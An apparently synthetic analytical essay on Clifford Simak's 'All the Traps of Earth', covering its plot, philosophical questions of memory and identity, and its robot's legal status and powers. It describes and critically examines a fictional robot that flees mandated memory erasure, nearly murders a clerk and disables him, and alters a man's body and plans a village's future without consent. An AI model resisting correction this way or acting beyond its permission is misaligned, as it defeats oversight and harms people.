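# Clifford D. Simak's "All the Traps of Earth" (1960)

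## The story, its author and its first publication

"All the Traps of Earth" is a science fiction story by the American writer Clifford D. Simak about a household robot who runs away from Earth to keep his memories. It first appeared in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in March 1960.

Simak (1960) opens with the robot, Richard Daniel, finishing a handwritten inventory of everything his owners, the Barringtons, have left behind. The last of the family has died, and the contents of the house will go to public auction to pay its debts. After the furniture, the paintings, the china and the silver, the robot adds a final entry: "One domestic robot, Richard Daniel, antiquated but in good repair." On Earth he is chattel, movable property that people can own and sell. Under what may be called the hundred-year law, no robot may continue a single life for more than a hundred years, and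 Richard Daniel has lived for six hundred. Before anyone can buy him, he must undergo reorientation, which would erase his memories and give him a better body and a quicker mind.

### The author

Simak was born in 1904 on his grandfather's farm in Millville, Wisconsin, and taught school for several years before he took his first newspaper job in 1929, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science Fiction Novelist Clifford Donald Simak, 83*. He joined the Minneapolis Star in 1939 and remained a newspaperman until 1976, writing his fiction at home after work. His first story came out in 1931. His mature work is usually called pastoral science fiction. Linda Hall Library's *Clifford Simak* (2026) attributes this label to his characters, who are simple country people, often in rural Wisconsin, who stumble into a meeting between worlds. His best-known book is *City* (1952), a set of linked tales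 in which people abandon first the cities and then the Earth. By early 1960 he was 55 and had recently won a Hugo, one of the field's main awards, for "The Big Front Yard", which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Simak, Clifford D* counts among the high points of his decade. He died in 1988.

### Publication and length

Robert P. Mills edited the March 1960 issue, which ran to 132 pages and cost forty cents. Emory University's *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, an index of its contents, lists Simak alongside Poul Anderson, Ray Bradbury and Theodore Sturgeon. A later review, Fantasy Literature's *All the Traps of Earth by Clifford D. Simak*, wrongly dates the first publication to January 1960. The Emory index and the catalogue entry in Telltale Books' *All the Traps of Earth* both give March.

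All three class the story as a novelette. Locus' *Users Guide*, written for an index of science fiction awards, describes "novelette" and "novella" as "somewhat interchangeable in general parlance" but notes that publishers and award-givers in the genre use them more strictly. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction defines a novelette as 7,500 to 17,500 words and a novella as 17,500 to 40,000. Simak's story has roughly 16,000, near the top of the novelette range. Those limits date only from the early 1970s, however. In 1960 the Hugo Awards had just merged novelettes and short stories into a single class for short fiction.

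### The Barrington house

With the inventory done, Richard Daniel walks through the house for the last time. Above the mantel hangs the sword that Jonathon Barrington wore in the American Civil War. Below it are a yachting cup and a jar of dust that Tony Barrington brought back from the fifth landing on the Moon. There is also a chronometer from the family's long-scrapped spacecraft, which used to travel the asteroids. Portraits cover the walls. Richard Daniel knew every Barrington of the last six centuries, among them a judge, an adventurer and the head of a corporation. Danley Barrington, who has a pirate's scowling face, first built the family fortune.

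The portrait next to the judge's is of Johnson Joseph Barrington, who once headed the Bureau of Paranormal Research. Simak calls the Bureau an "old lost dream of mankind", gives it one sentence and never names it again. This easily missed detail foreshadows a development in the first half of the story, when the family's robot begins to show the kind of powers that people had spent centuries trying and failing to acquire.

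The line ended with Aunt Hortense, who died in a bedroom upstairs. The Barringtons were kind to Richard Daniel. They gave him a double name, a mark of affection that few robots receive, and a cubby of his own behind the kitchen. They also kept him illegally for five hundred years. He seldom went out, and the family had friends in politics.

He has already looked for help. A lawyer was sympathetic but saw no way around the statute, and a minister could not tell him whether a robot has a soul. So he has made his own plan.

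### The flight from Earth

He has hidden three stacks of bills, the tips and Christmas presents of many years, under a loose floorboard in the cubby. He locks most of the money in a compartment in his chest. He puts on a cloak, a hat that is slightly too small and the trousers of a portly dead uncle. The regular shoes in the house are all too small, so he wears galoshes, although it is summer. He also takes his attachments, a bag of tools and fittings for his body that he has almost never used. Once he closes the front door, he is breaking three laws, and any citizen may stop him. A robot may not run off, wear clothes or go out at night without a master's permission.

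He loses his nerve at a brightly lit shopping center. A police whistle blows and he bolts, crashing through a picket fence and a clothesline with a pack of dogs behind him. He hides in a lilac thicket, hears no siren, and realizes with some embarrassment that he has mostly been running from his own guilt. He then lopes along the highway to the spaceport, slowing to a walk whenever a car comes by.

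Richard Daniel had planned to join a gang of robots loading a starship, carry a package up the ramp and stay in the hold. He finds such a gang at once, but the line is too tight and the floodlights are too strong. His old body would also give him away among the smooth, shining robots. The crew is already boarding when he realizes that he does not need to be inside the ship. He circles around to its dark side, straps suction discs to his knees, elbows, wrists and feet, and climbs the hull. The rockets start while he is still six feet short of the last anchor post. He lunges, catches it and hangs on through the takeoff.

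Once the engines stop, he clips himself to the hull with a short steel cable and waits. He needs no air, food or sleep. He worries about the cold, and then about hyperspace, the region outside ordinary space and time through which starships travel. The passengers cross it behind insulating walls, and he has no idea what it will do to an unprotected mind.

When the ship enters hyperspace, his mind scatters across the universe. He seems to be in a hundred places at once, and trying to pull himself together only drives the pieces further apart, so he stops trying. Slowly his reason returns, and he gathers the fragments into several piles and looks around. He senses the insides of stars and the whole galaxy from above. There is no time, fear or wonder there. When the ship drops back into normal space, he is a small, cold robot on its hull again, unable to remember what he had almost understood.

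### The robot planet

The ship lands on a world of thick, corrosive fog. Richard Daniel slips away unseen. When he looks back, he sees the ship as a diagram, with some part of it vaguely wrong. He cannot tell what the fault is, and he walks on into the town.

The town has no houses, churches or restaurants, only barracks, warehouses and industrial plants. Humans cannot live on this planet, so robots work it for them. At a barracks for transients, Richard Daniel meets a clerk whose body is almost as old as his own. A court punished the clerk for neglecting his job as a warehouse foreman by moving his brain into an antique body that somebody had brought back from an Earth junkyard as a joke. The town has only one such body, so it can punish only one criminal at a time. The clerk guesses that Richard Daniel is a fugitive, makes no objection, and asks for payment in advance.

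Richard Daniel rents a room and cannot feel at home in it. He is wondering whether to reboard the ship when he suddenly understands the diagram. An injector valve is out of order. He runs for the spaceport, shouting, but the ship explodes on takeoff and everyone aboard dies.

Richard Daniel then thinks of his own position. He came off that ship, he is a known runaway, and he rushed out seconds before the blast. Only the clerk knows all this. Richard Daniel trips over a steel bar from the wreckage and picks it up. By the time he raises it behind the clerk's back, he has argued himself into murder. At that moment he sees the clerk, too, as a diagram. He thinks of one wire coming loose and one coil burning out, and the clerk drops to the street, disabled but repairable. This is the first time he has used his new power, the diagram sense, to change anything. He hides the body under a building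 and goes back to his room.

There he feels so homesick that he wonders whether he should have let them reorient him. He decides to take a walk, and in the lobby a robot named Andy greets him as Hubert, the clerk's name. The court has convicted somebody else, Hubert's sentence is over, and Andy has come to put him back into his proper body, newly polished and modernized. Richard Daniel starts to explain, then thanks Andy and lets him make the switch. He remembers only afterwards that his money is still in the chest of his old body. He turns Andy into a diagram, undoes a connection, moves the money while Andy is unconscious, and restores the connection. Andy gets up puzzled, and Richard Daniel advises him to get checked for a faulty relay.

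The new body creates another problem, because others mistake him for Hubert. Robots in the street congratulate him on his release, and he is expected at work in a warehouse where he would recognize nobody. A battered cargo ship happens to be landing, so he strides up its ramp as if he had every right to and hides in the hold.

### The *Rambler*

The *Rambler* is a tramp ship that goes from port to port, carrying whatever cargo it can find. In his hiding place, Richard Daniel calls up a diagram of the entire ship and passes the time repairing it by thought. He tightens a loose fitting, restores a failing circuit and stops a leak in a pump. After several hundred hours, a crewman discovers him. The captain asks for his name, his planet and his owner, and Richard Daniel refuses to answer, though a robot should never refuse a human. The captain, who has long wanted a robot but could not afford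 one, does not insist.

Richard Daniel scrubs and paints the ship and handles its cargo, dull work that leaves him time to think. He finds he can now read the crew's minds and bodies as patterns of symbols, and what he reads fills him with contempt, which he has never felt for a human before. Then Jenks, the cook, comes down with appendicitis. The ship's doctor, Abram Wells, is a drunk whose hands shake too badly to operate. Jenks suddenly recovers because Richard Daniel has cured him. Wells sits in his chair and weeps. Down in the hold, Richard Daniel is aghast at his own daring and tells nobody what he did.

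His ambitions grow on the voyage. He thinks that perhaps robots were always meant to have these powers, and that perhaps he is the messiah who will lead them out of the wilderness. Lost in these thoughts, he walks past the captain without noticing him, and the captain, furious at the snub, promises to work him harder. Their next port is Sleepy Hollow, on the planet Arcadia.

### Sleepy Hollow

Sleepy Hollow is a small farming village on a river, surrounded by forest. It is autumn and the crops are ripening. The villagers have goods to send, but their radio is broken, so they had no warning of the ship, and it will have to wait while they bring the goods up. The captain is losing money on the stop and sends Richard Daniel down to tell them they have an hour.

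He walks across a meadow into the village. A dog follows him, growling at first and then curious. Children are shouting somewhere, and a sick baby cries in one of the cabins. Three horse-drawn wagons come around the bend, loaded mostly with pharmaceutical materials, the only thing the village has worth shipping. The first driver tells him that no ship has called for almost three years and that the next may take another three or more, then offers him a ride back up to the port.

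Richard Daniel says that he is staying and that the captain can come down and talk about it if he objects. "I am my own robot," he says. The driver chuckles and tells him to make himself at home.

Left in the street, he thinks about the baby, the radio and all the work to be done. These people need him, and he finds that he needs to be needed. He imagines a new Earth growing up here over the generations, and himself passing on his powers to its people instead of liberating robots. He is astonished at how readily he makes the sacrifice. Less than an hour earlier, he had congratulated himself on escaping all the traps of Earth. Now he thinks he has walked into the last and greatest of them, and then realizes that this trap was always inside him, not on Arcadia or any other world. He walks serenely down the wagon track with the dog at his heels. In the final sentence, the baby is still crying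 in its crib, somewhere just down the street.

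## Memory erasure, identity and legal standing

Richard Daniel leaves Earth because he believes reorientation would destroy something essential to him. The lawyer he consults believes it would not. They disagree about what makes someone the same individual over time, and the lawyer never considers whether a robot might be entitled to refuse it.

### The hundred-year law

The law forbids "continuation of a single life greater than a hundred years." The limit applies to each life, so an owner can keep a robot working for many centuries if reorientation starts a new life at least once every hundred years.

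At the lawyer's door, Richard Daniel turns to ask why such a silly law exists, then decides that he already knows. Humans seldom live much past a hundred, and he thinks they are too vain to let a servant live longer. But a robot is too valuable to junk after a century of work. Periodic erasure lets the owner keep the machine without the indignity of knowing that his faithful servant might outlive him by thousands of years.

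Only Richard Daniel gives this explanation. No legislator or owner confirms it, and he passes up his one chance to ask a lawyer. Other characters support the part about value. The captain of the *Rambler*, for example, says that he has never bought a robot because they are so expensive. The part about vanity is a guess, and another motive would fit the facts about as well. The lawyer mentions that reorientation removes "old loyalties", and a buyer would presumably prefer a servant who is not still devoted to the previous family.

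If vanity is the motive, the lawmakers must think that the old servant is gone once his memories are, because otherwise he would still outlive his masters. The wording of the law supports this reading, since erasure can satisfy it only by ending one life and beginning another. The law therefore fits Richard Daniel's view of reorientation better than the lawyer's.

### The lawyer's case

The lawyer cannot understand why Richard Daniel objects "so bitterly." He first argues that Richard Daniel would survive the process, telling him, "You'll still be Richard Daniel." He says a reoriented robot keeps "a certain sense of basic identity" that nobody could take away even if they wished, but he does not explain what this consists of. Richard Daniel answers that he must be himself and could not face being anybody else.

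The lawyer then claims that memories are not very important and that the robot will collect another set. Richard Daniel replies that his memories are all he has, his one worthwhile possession after six centuries with the same family. They give him perspective and a niche. A new set might be just as large and pleasant, but it would not include the Barringtons.

The lawyer suggests that the memories may become painful now that the Barringtons are dead. Richard Daniel says that they comfort him. The lawyer replies that a brand-new robot will need no comfort and will have no leftover guilts or frustrated aspirations to trouble it. This is the weakest step in his case. He proposes to remove both the comfort and the need for it, and the same reasoning would justify taking anything from anyone, as long as one also removed the wish to have it back.

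Finally, the lawyer points out that Richard Daniel would gain a better body, better mental tools and more intelligence. Richard Daniel does not answer and gets up to leave. Later, on the robot planet, he acquires a modern body without losing a single memory, and he is delighted with it. This shows that the new body, at least, does not depend on the erasure.

The lawyer and Richard Daniel are partly addressing different questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, people often confuse whether someone still exists with whether she has become a different sort of person. A woman who loses much of her memory and changes dramatically in character may be "a different person" in the everyday sense, but saying so assumes that she still exists and has changed. The lawyer promises Richard Daniel that he will still exist, but much of Richard Daniel's reply is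 about the sort of person he would be.

Later, in his rented room on the robot planet, Richard Daniel recalls the lawyer's warning about painful memories and thinks it might have been wiser to start over. By then his memories of the house are hurting him, as the lawyer had warned. He also assumes, without noticing it, that the robot who started over would have been himself, which is close to what he denied in the lawyer's office. But he is homesick and badly shaken when he thinks this, and he never comes back to it.

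### Locke's prince and Williams's prisoner

Philosophers have used imaginary cases to test this kind of disagreement. Simak cites none of these cases, and one of the two most useful here was published ten years after his story.

The older case, which favors the robot, comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (book II, chapter 27), he imagines a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with all its princely thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, the prince then lives on in the man others identify as the cobbler, because his consciousness has gone there. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times and places, and this does not depend on having the same body or soul.

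Locke also discusses the opposite case, which is closer to reorientation. If a soul permanently loses all consciousness of its past, he holds that a new person begins, although the soul is the same. He had met a man who was convinced that his soul had once been Socrates's. Since the man remembered nothing that Socrates did, Locke saw no reason to call them the same person. If we put a robot's brain in place of the soul, the robot that wakes up after reorientation is a new person. It would be free of Richard Daniel's guilt, as the lawyer promises, but only because it would not be Richard Daniel.

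Memory alone is a poor test of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and in old age she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If direct memory determines identity, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, but the old woman is not the student, which is impossible. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century therefore prefer some form of psychological continuity, in which overlapping chains of memory, belief, character and intention link a mind at one time to a mind at a later one.

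This leaves the lawyer more room to argue than Locke does. Some of the links would hold if Richard Daniel's habits, skills and manner of speaking survived reorientation. But the lawyer says that Richard Daniel would lose his loyalties and aspirations along with his memories, which seems to leave little of the chain.

A thought experiment in *The Self and the Future*, by the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1970), favors the lawyer. A man learns that his captor will torture him tomorrow, and he is afraid. The captor adds that the man will have forgotten this announcement by then, but he is still afraid. Next he hears that he will have forgotten everything he now remembers, then that he will have false memories instead, and finally that these will match the past of another living person. Williams argues that fear remains the right response at every step. People can imagine waking from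 an accident in great pain with no idea who they are, and they do not want that to happen. If the man has reason to dread pain that comes after total amnesia, it seems that he will still exist to feel it.

Suppose a cruel buyer is waiting at the Barrington auction. If Richard Daniel would fear for himself on hearing what the buyer does to robots, then he too seems to expect to survive reorientation.

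The parallel is imperfect. Williams chose physical pain because it depends so little on character or belief, and he grants that other fears may not carry over. A man terrified of heights has less reason to dread a mountaintop if he will lose the phobia before he gets there. It is unclear whether Richard Daniel can feel physical pain. When an explosion throws him down a street, he checks himself over and finds a dent or two. He does suffer from loneliness and homesickness, but those depend heavily on memory. Reorientation would also give him a new body, whereas Williams's prisoner keeps his own.

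Even if the parallel holds, it shows only that Richard Daniel would survive the erasure. Williams points out that many people are appalled by the prospect of contented madness, although they would not be once they were mad. His prisoner has two things to dread, the torture and what will happen to his mind beforehand. The lawyer overlooks the second when he says there will be "nothing to regret". Richard Daniel is objecting while he still remembers his life, and telling him that a robot with no memory of it will be content does not answer his objection.

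Williams's paper opens with a different thought experiment, in which a machine exchanges the information in two people's brains. One of the resulting people will then receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. Each participant must choose beforehand, selfishly, who gets which. It seems rational to choose the money for the body that will have one's memories, as Richard Daniel would. Williams ends by leaning toward choosing it for one's original body, though he calls that choice risky.

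The two experiments differ in point of view. *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021) examines this difference. Williams claims that imagining such a case from the inside supports bodily continuity, and that imagining it from the outside supports psychological continuity. Simak's characters reverse this pattern. The robot, speaking for himself, wants to keep his memories, while the lawyer, as an outsider, sees the same robot before and after the erasure.

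### An old mind in a new body

On the robot planet, Richard Daniel goes through something like the reverse of reorientation, losing his body but keeping his memory. Andy, a robot who mistakes him for the clerk Hubert, disconnects his optic nerve and lifts his skull off his shoulders. Once the last connection is gone, Richard Daniel can still think but has no senses. It occurs to him that the robots may have found him out and may store his brain for a hundred years, with no way for him to measure the time. Then his sight returns, followed by his other senses one by one. The new body feels awkward, but he never wonders whether he is still Richard Daniel.

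The first thing Richard Daniel sees from his new body is the old one leaning in the corner. He feels sorry for it, because it served him well for six hundred years and he thinks it deserves better than to be a "shabby jailhouse" for the planet's next convict, whose brain is already lying on the desk. He tells himself with contempt that he is becoming an expert at deserting old friends, first the house and now this. When he left Earth, he packed his bag of attachments because they were "a part of him," but now he gives up his entire body and mourns it as he might a companion.

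Locke compared a change of body to a change of clothes, and he added that a prince in a cobbler's body would still be the cobbler to everyone except himself. Richard Daniel experiences this within minutes of switching bodies, when robots in the street shake his hand and call him Hubert. The captain of the *Rambler* later remarks that a robot has one serial number on its body and another on its brain, so after the switch Richard Daniel carries the numbers of two different robots.

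The robots' own court evidently thinks that a robot goes wherever his brain goes. It punished Hubert by moving his brain into a decrepit body, which would not have punished him if he had stayed behind in his previous body. The court also assumed that life is worse in a bad body, so the lawyer had a point when he counted a better body as a benefit.

The question is harder for human beings. Many people feel that a person would go with their transplanted brain, but philosophers known as animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their view implies that the donor would stay behind with an empty head. This objection does not apply to Richard Daniel, who is not an organism, and animalists can accept that an intelligent robot might be a person.

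The transfer does not settle Richard Daniel's argument with the lawyer, though. His brain and his memories are moved together, so the outcome is consistent with identifying him with either one. To decide between the two views, Simak would need to show a brain that had lost its memories. Reorientation, which Richard Daniel ran away to avoid, would have produced one.

### Property with duties

None of this changes his legal position on Earth. A legal person has standing in law and rights that others must respect. Richard Daniel is chattel, with "no rights at all", and now that the family is gone, nobody will speak for him.

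Unlike a sword or a yachting cup, Richard Daniel can nevertheless break the law, so he has some of a person's duties but none of a person's rights. The lawyer tells him that he himself is in violation of the hundred-year law, then wonders how the family got away with it. Adventures Fantastic's *Simak's "All the Traps of Earth"* (2019) also calls him a lawbreaker, although the family's influence kept his mind intact. He breaks three more laws by leaving the house.

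All three rules protect owners' interests or keep robots subordinate. The ban on running off protects the owner's property. The ban on clothes presumably prevents robots from passing as human, which is what Richard Daniel is trying to do. The rule against going out at night without permission makes sense only if every robot has a master to ask, but the last Barrington is dead and nobody has bought him yet. Dancourt, the estate administrator, is not due until morning.

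Simak also does not say whether the robot can legally own anything. The robot regards his savings and his attachments as his own, and he is proud of having a room.

The lawyer treats Richard Daniel with more respect than the law does. He promises not to inform on him and refuses a fee, joking that he never charges anyone older than five hundred. Yet he discusses memory erasure only in terms of whether Richard Daniel would be better off. He does not mention a right to refuse, which a human patient usually has even when an operation would do him good, because the statute does not give robots one.

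Moral personhood is separate from legal standing and belongs to any being that counts in its own right. In *Towards Posthuman Personhood*, a master's thesis on robots in the fiction of Simak and Isaac Asimov, Dewan (2021) uses six criteria drawn from the philosophers Mary Anne Warren and Susan Leigh Anderson: sentience, emotionality, reason, the ability to communicate, self-awareness and moral agency. Dewan concludes that Simak's robots fully meet all six and seem like human beings in metal disguise.

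Richard Daniel fits that description well. He is frightened on the hull of the starship, he reasons with a lawyer, and he is thankful when he finds he has not killed the clerk. But the reader knows much of this only because Simak reports his thoughts. Dewan gives this inner monologue as a reason the story suits close analysis. The people on Earth who must decide how to treat him can judge only by what he does and what he tells them.

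### The minister and the expert witness

Richard Daniel's visit to the minister goes worse than his visit to the lawyer. He reflects afterwards that lawyers have statutes to guide them and so suffer little over personal decisions. The minister has to make up his own mind. He would normally recommend patience, humility and prayer, but he is not certain he can here. Richard Daniel asks whether this is because he has no soul. The minister says the question has puzzled the best minds in the church for centuries. When Richard Daniel suggests that each man must answer it in his own heart, the minister cries out that he wishes he could.

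Richard Daniel then tries to help the minister by saying that he sometimes suspects he has a soul. Later he thinks this was unkind and must have confused the minister, because coming from a robot it was "not opinion only, but expert evidence."

Richard Daniel is the only witness to his own experience. If he is sincere, his remark is good evidence of a mind that can think about itself and wonder what it is, which is most of what Locke required of a person. It is much weaker evidence of a soul, since he only sometimes suspects that he has one. Locke thought that people do not know what kind of substance does their thinking, and a robot has no obvious advantage. The minister also cannot rule out that Richard Daniel talks this way only because he spent six hundred years among people who did.

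The minister's parishioners cannot prove that they have souls either, and they too learned to talk about souls from other people. He presumably recommends prayer to them without asking for evidence. He would need a reason besides the lack of proof to treat Richard Daniel differently, and he does not offer one.

Even if the minister had clearly said that Richard Daniel had a soul, that would not have protected his memories. A soul that could outlast every memory would be very like the "basic identity" that the lawyer says nobody can remove. The minister's answer would have strengthened the lawyer's claim that Richard Daniel would survive reorientation, but it would also have made auctioning him much harder to defend.

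## New powers, self-rule and the choice to serve

Richard Daniel runs away to keep what he already has, but on the way he unexpectedly gains a power that no human or robot has had before, and a freedom he doesn't know how to use. The lawyer and the minister had to consider only how others may treat a robot, but the rest of the story is more about what a robot may do to other people.

### How the diagram sense develops

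Richard Daniel's new power begins in hyperspace. While his mind is scattered, he feels that the ordinary world had kept him in bondage and that time and space no longer confine him. He grasps facts he has never thought about before, but he has no words for them and cannot sort them into separate pieces of knowledge. Simak first hints at the power he will bring back by calling the universe he perceives there "more diagrammatic". As he collects himself, he thinks that he has "to reorient", the same word the lawyer used for the erasure he is fleeing. That legal procedure would also have given him better mental tools, but it would have taken away his past, which he keeps in hyperspace.

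Back in normal space, he thinks he has lost everything he learned, but some of it remains and emerges in stages. At first he can perceive a fault, such as the one in the injector valve, without understanding it. The diagram is still coming back to him in bits and pieces as he runs to the port to give warning. Afterwards he blames himself for being too slow and stupid to save the people aboard. This is harsh, since the Barringtons used to joke that he had no aptitude for machines despite being one, and he had little reason to trust what he saw.

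With Hubert, the clerk, Richard Daniel perceives and acts in the same instant. He only thinks of a wire coming loose, and Hubert falls. Because a passing thought is enough at this stage, he is dangerous to anyone nearby when he is frightened. He has more control with Andy, the robot who gives him Hubert's body. He chooses the connection in advance and has an arm out to catch Andy as he drops.

Aboard the *Rambler*, Richard Daniel can hold a diagram of the whole ship in his mind while he repairs it. Then he sees the captain as a diagram too, made of strange symbols, some plainly chemical and others he cannot identify. With practice he learns to read them, and by the time Jenks, the cook, falls ill, he finds healing an inflamed appendix about as hard as fixing an engine. In Sleepy Hollow he senses the entire village almost as if he had called up a diagram of it, though he is not aware of seeing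 one.

After the attack on Hubert, Richard Daniel suspects that there may never have been any diagrams, and that he senses a thing's purpose and function directly while his subconscious supplies the blueprint as a comparison he can follow. Dewan calls this power intuition, meaning reaching an answer without conscious, step-by-step reasoning. Intuition fits the injector valve well, but it can't explain how the wire in Hubert's body moved. The story also needs telekinesis, the ability to move things by thought, which Dewan credits him with as well.

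### Why a robot has it and humans do not

Richard Daniel never settles on an explanation for his new power. He first guesses that something in hyperspace stretched his mind. If so, anybody might gain the power by crossing hyperspace without insulation, and he later wonders whether humans could have "this, and more" in the same way. Hidden on the *Rambler*, he considers whether robots were always meant to inherit the paranormal powers and he is the first of many.

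After curing the cook, Richard Daniel tries to work out why he might have a power that humans sought in vain for centuries. It feels like an instinct, but robots have no instincts, so he wonders whether it compensates for that lack. He also speculates that humans failed to find it because the instincts of the body are at odds with those of the mind.

His only evidence is one robot who crossed hyperspace once on the outside of a ship. Exposure to hyperspace explains why the power appeared when it did, after six hundred years with no sign of it, but leaves open whether a human would have gained the same power or even survived. The other two guesses might explain why a robot has the power, but not why no robot had it earlier.

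The guess about instincts also fits badly with the ending, where Richard Daniel hopes to pass his powers on to the villagers. If their bodies block the power, he cannot simply teach it to them. His theories tend to change with his plans, and by then he has a new one, that humans were meant to gain the power through one of their own creations and that this may have been the purpose of robots from the start.

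### The outlaw's argument

In Richard Daniel's head, a voice that Simak calls a leech argues for killing Hubert. It says he has made himself an outlaw by rejecting human law. Because the law no longer protects him, he is fair prey, and the only law left to him is self-preservation. The voice adds that Hubert is the only witness who can connect him with the ship, and that since he has already broken several laws, he may as well break another, or a hundred.

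The first step is somewhat persuasive. The law on Earth gives him duties and no rights, so it has a weak claim on his obedience. But he still has obligations to Hubert, who had no part in making the law and has done him no harm. The rules he broke when he left the house protected owners, whereas a rule against killing protects the victim. The leech ignores this difference and treats murder and wearing a dead uncle's trousers as the same kind of offense. Richard Daniel's own grievance also counts against him. He left Earth because other people meant to end the life he had been living, for their own convenience, and now he is about to do the same to Hubert.

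He does object that the robots have laws and courts of their own. The leech answers that this is little more than tribal law, under which the stranger is always wrong. He accepts this "without half thinking", although Hubert has told him that nobody minds fugitives who behave themselves and that some of the most prominent citizens arrived as fugitives. The only punishment he knows the court to use is being put in a body much like the one he already has. The argument is poor even on selfish grounds, because he is innocent of the explosion and killing Hubert would make him guilty of a crime.

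He raises the steel bar anyway, and nothing in the text suggests that he relents. The diagram appears, he has his passing thought, and Hubert is lying on the cobblestones. He is thankful that "almost miraculously, he had not killed", and later refers to the murder he was "fully ready to commit". Dewan writes that Richard Daniel takes a morally upright stance and so disables Hubert harmlessly, but the order of events leaves no time for that decision. His relief still matters, because a robot who fully believed the leech would have had no reason to feel it. But he also reflects that disabling Hubert has served his purpose as well as killing him would have.

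"Harmlessly" is also too generous a word for how Richard Daniel treats Hubert. He pushes Hubert into a gap about a foot high beneath a building, goes back to his room and wipes off the dirt. When he hears someone calling Hubert's name, he decides to let them hunt. He then leaves the planet in the refurbished body that was waiting for Hubert. Hubert's fate is close to the storage Richard Daniel feared for his own brain during the transfer. Minutes later he reconnects Andy, so he knows he can undo at least some damage of this kind, but he does not go back. Much later, crossing the meadow at Sleepy Hollow, he wonders with a "twinge of guilt" whether anyone has found Hubert yet.

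Adventures Fantastic remarks that Richard Daniel's new abilities let him commit crimes he would never have thought of before. That is true of what he does to Andy, but he had already thought of the crime against Hubert, and his new power made it a lesser one.

### Contempt and the cook

On Earth, Richard Daniel considers humans illogical but kind. After he gets his new body, he wonders whether his power might give him an edge over humans as well as other robots. He calls the thought blasphemous, but notices that he is less contrite about it than he should be. When the first mate of the *Rambler* tells him that he is presumably industrious and would like to get along, he feels laughter rising in him for the first time. He then feels contempt, which he takes a long time to recognize.

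He thinks the cause may be that these men are meaner than the humans he knew, or that he is now greater than any human being. He hopes he is not greater, because it would be a loss to him if he could never again look at people as he had looked at the Barringtons.

He also notices that he has never known any humans as thoroughly as he knows the crew. He reads their motives directly, and at times he wishes he could not. His comparison of them with the Barringtons is unfair, because he knew the Barringtons only by how they treated him. They might have seemed worse if he had been able to read their minds too.

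When Jenks falls ill, Richard Daniel heals a man he despises, for no reward and at some risk of giving himself away. The case for acting is strong, because the ship's doctor has just said that he would kill Jenks if he operated. But nobody asks Jenks, who never learns that someone has altered his body, and Richard Daniel does not understand how his own technique works. Afterwards he is aghast that he, a robot, dared to interfere with a human body. He worries that he has overstepped his rank and does not consider Jenks's consent. The lawyer had similarly considered only whether reorientation would be beneficial. The two cases still differ greatly, because Richard Daniel had refused reorientation, whereas Jenks would almost certainly have agreed to be healed.

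Richard Daniel keeps the cure secret and wonders whether glory may mean nothing to a robot, or whether he may despise these men too much to want their respect. Moments later he imagines that his name will be spoken when his brain is flaking into rust. So he does want glory, though from others. Yet when the captain rages at being snubbed, Richard Daniel wonders why the man guards his small position so jealously.

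### From messiah to teacher

The messiah idea rests on a bad inference. Richard Daniel thinks there must be some reason why he, of all robots, has learned this truth, and so he must have a mission to carry it to the others. But he gained his power by accident, because he could not get into the cargo hold on Earth, so there need not be any purpose behind it. He also has no plan for the mission. He does not know whether other robots could learn what he knows without riding through hyperspace on the outside of a ship, and he never tells any of them about it.

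In Sleepy Hollow he gives up the idea within minutes and comes to see himself as "a simple teacher of the human race". He is astonished at how willingly he makes the sacrifice. Other robots may lose more by it than he does, because those on Earth still live under the hundred-year law and the one robot who had thought of freeing them now works in a village.

Richard Daniel's new plan is more ambitious than the word "teacher" suggests. He lists a sick baby and a broken radio among his tasks, but also "a culture to be planned and guided", and he looks forward to a world "that he would make". He means to shape the villagers' society over generations, and they haven't agreed to any of this. One wagon driver, who knows nothing of his powers, has told him to make himself at home. He had also acted without asking on the *Rambler*, when he changed a man's body.

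His contempt, at least, is gone. He calls the driver "sir" and says he is pleased that they want him. He also seems to have stopped seeing people as patterns of symbols, which suggests that his contempt came more from how he was looking at the crew than from any greatness of his own.

### The last trap

Richard Daniel twice congratulates himself on escaping the traps of ownership, erasure and the police, first in the hold of the *Rambler* and again on the meadow at Sleepy Hollow. What Simak calls "the final and the fatal trap" is different, because Richard Daniel finds it "inside himself".

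The ending can be read as a free choice. On the robot planet, Richard Daniel realized that he had always known what he was running from but had never considered what he might be running to. He finds that destination in Sleepy Hollow. He arrives with money, a modern body and his new powers, and nobody there has bought him or given him an order. He leaves the captain's service, saying that he is his own robot and has more than repaid any debt. The people of so isolated a place do need his help. On this reading, "trap" is a wry word for attachment, since anyone who cares about other people is less free to leave them.

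The other reading is that a domestic robot has gone back into domestic service. He concludes that serving is "the purpose in him", which sounds more like a built-in function than a chosen career. He discovers his need to be needed only after he has announced that he is staying and the wagons have gone. On his first night out of the Barrington house he had felt like "a vacant hulk" with no purpose, and the village gives him one. "Fatal" is also a strong word for attachment. His serenity doesn't favor either reading, because a perfectly designed servant would also be serene. Adventures Fantastic finds the ending "perfectly consistent" with his character, but that would be true on either reading.

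Whatever makes Richard Daniel want to serve humans is probably not an irresistible urge that the makers built into every robot. The robots on the robot planet hold their own trials, and fugitives settle among them and prosper. Hubert got into trouble for goofing off, and nobody in the town shows any sign of missing human company.

Dewan sees a hint of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction, in Richard Daniel's decision. But Richard Daniel hears the sick baby as he enters the village, and it is still crying in the last sentence as he strolls down the street. A robot bound by the First Law could hardly have delayed that long. Dewan also suggests that the humans and the robot will each benefit from the arrangement, which fits better because Richard Daniel needs the humans to need him.

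Six hundred years with a single kind family would explain that need, even if the factory did not build it in. In that case, the trap lies in the memories he ran away to save. Reorientation would have removed it, as the lawyer implied when he promised an end to old loyalties, but only to prepare him for a new owner. This explanation accounts for more of the text than either of the simpler readings. It makes Richard Daniel free of an owner but leaves some doubt about whether he chooses his own aims, which autonomy also requires. He may have to wait three years for the next ship before he can test this.

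### Robots made to want to serve

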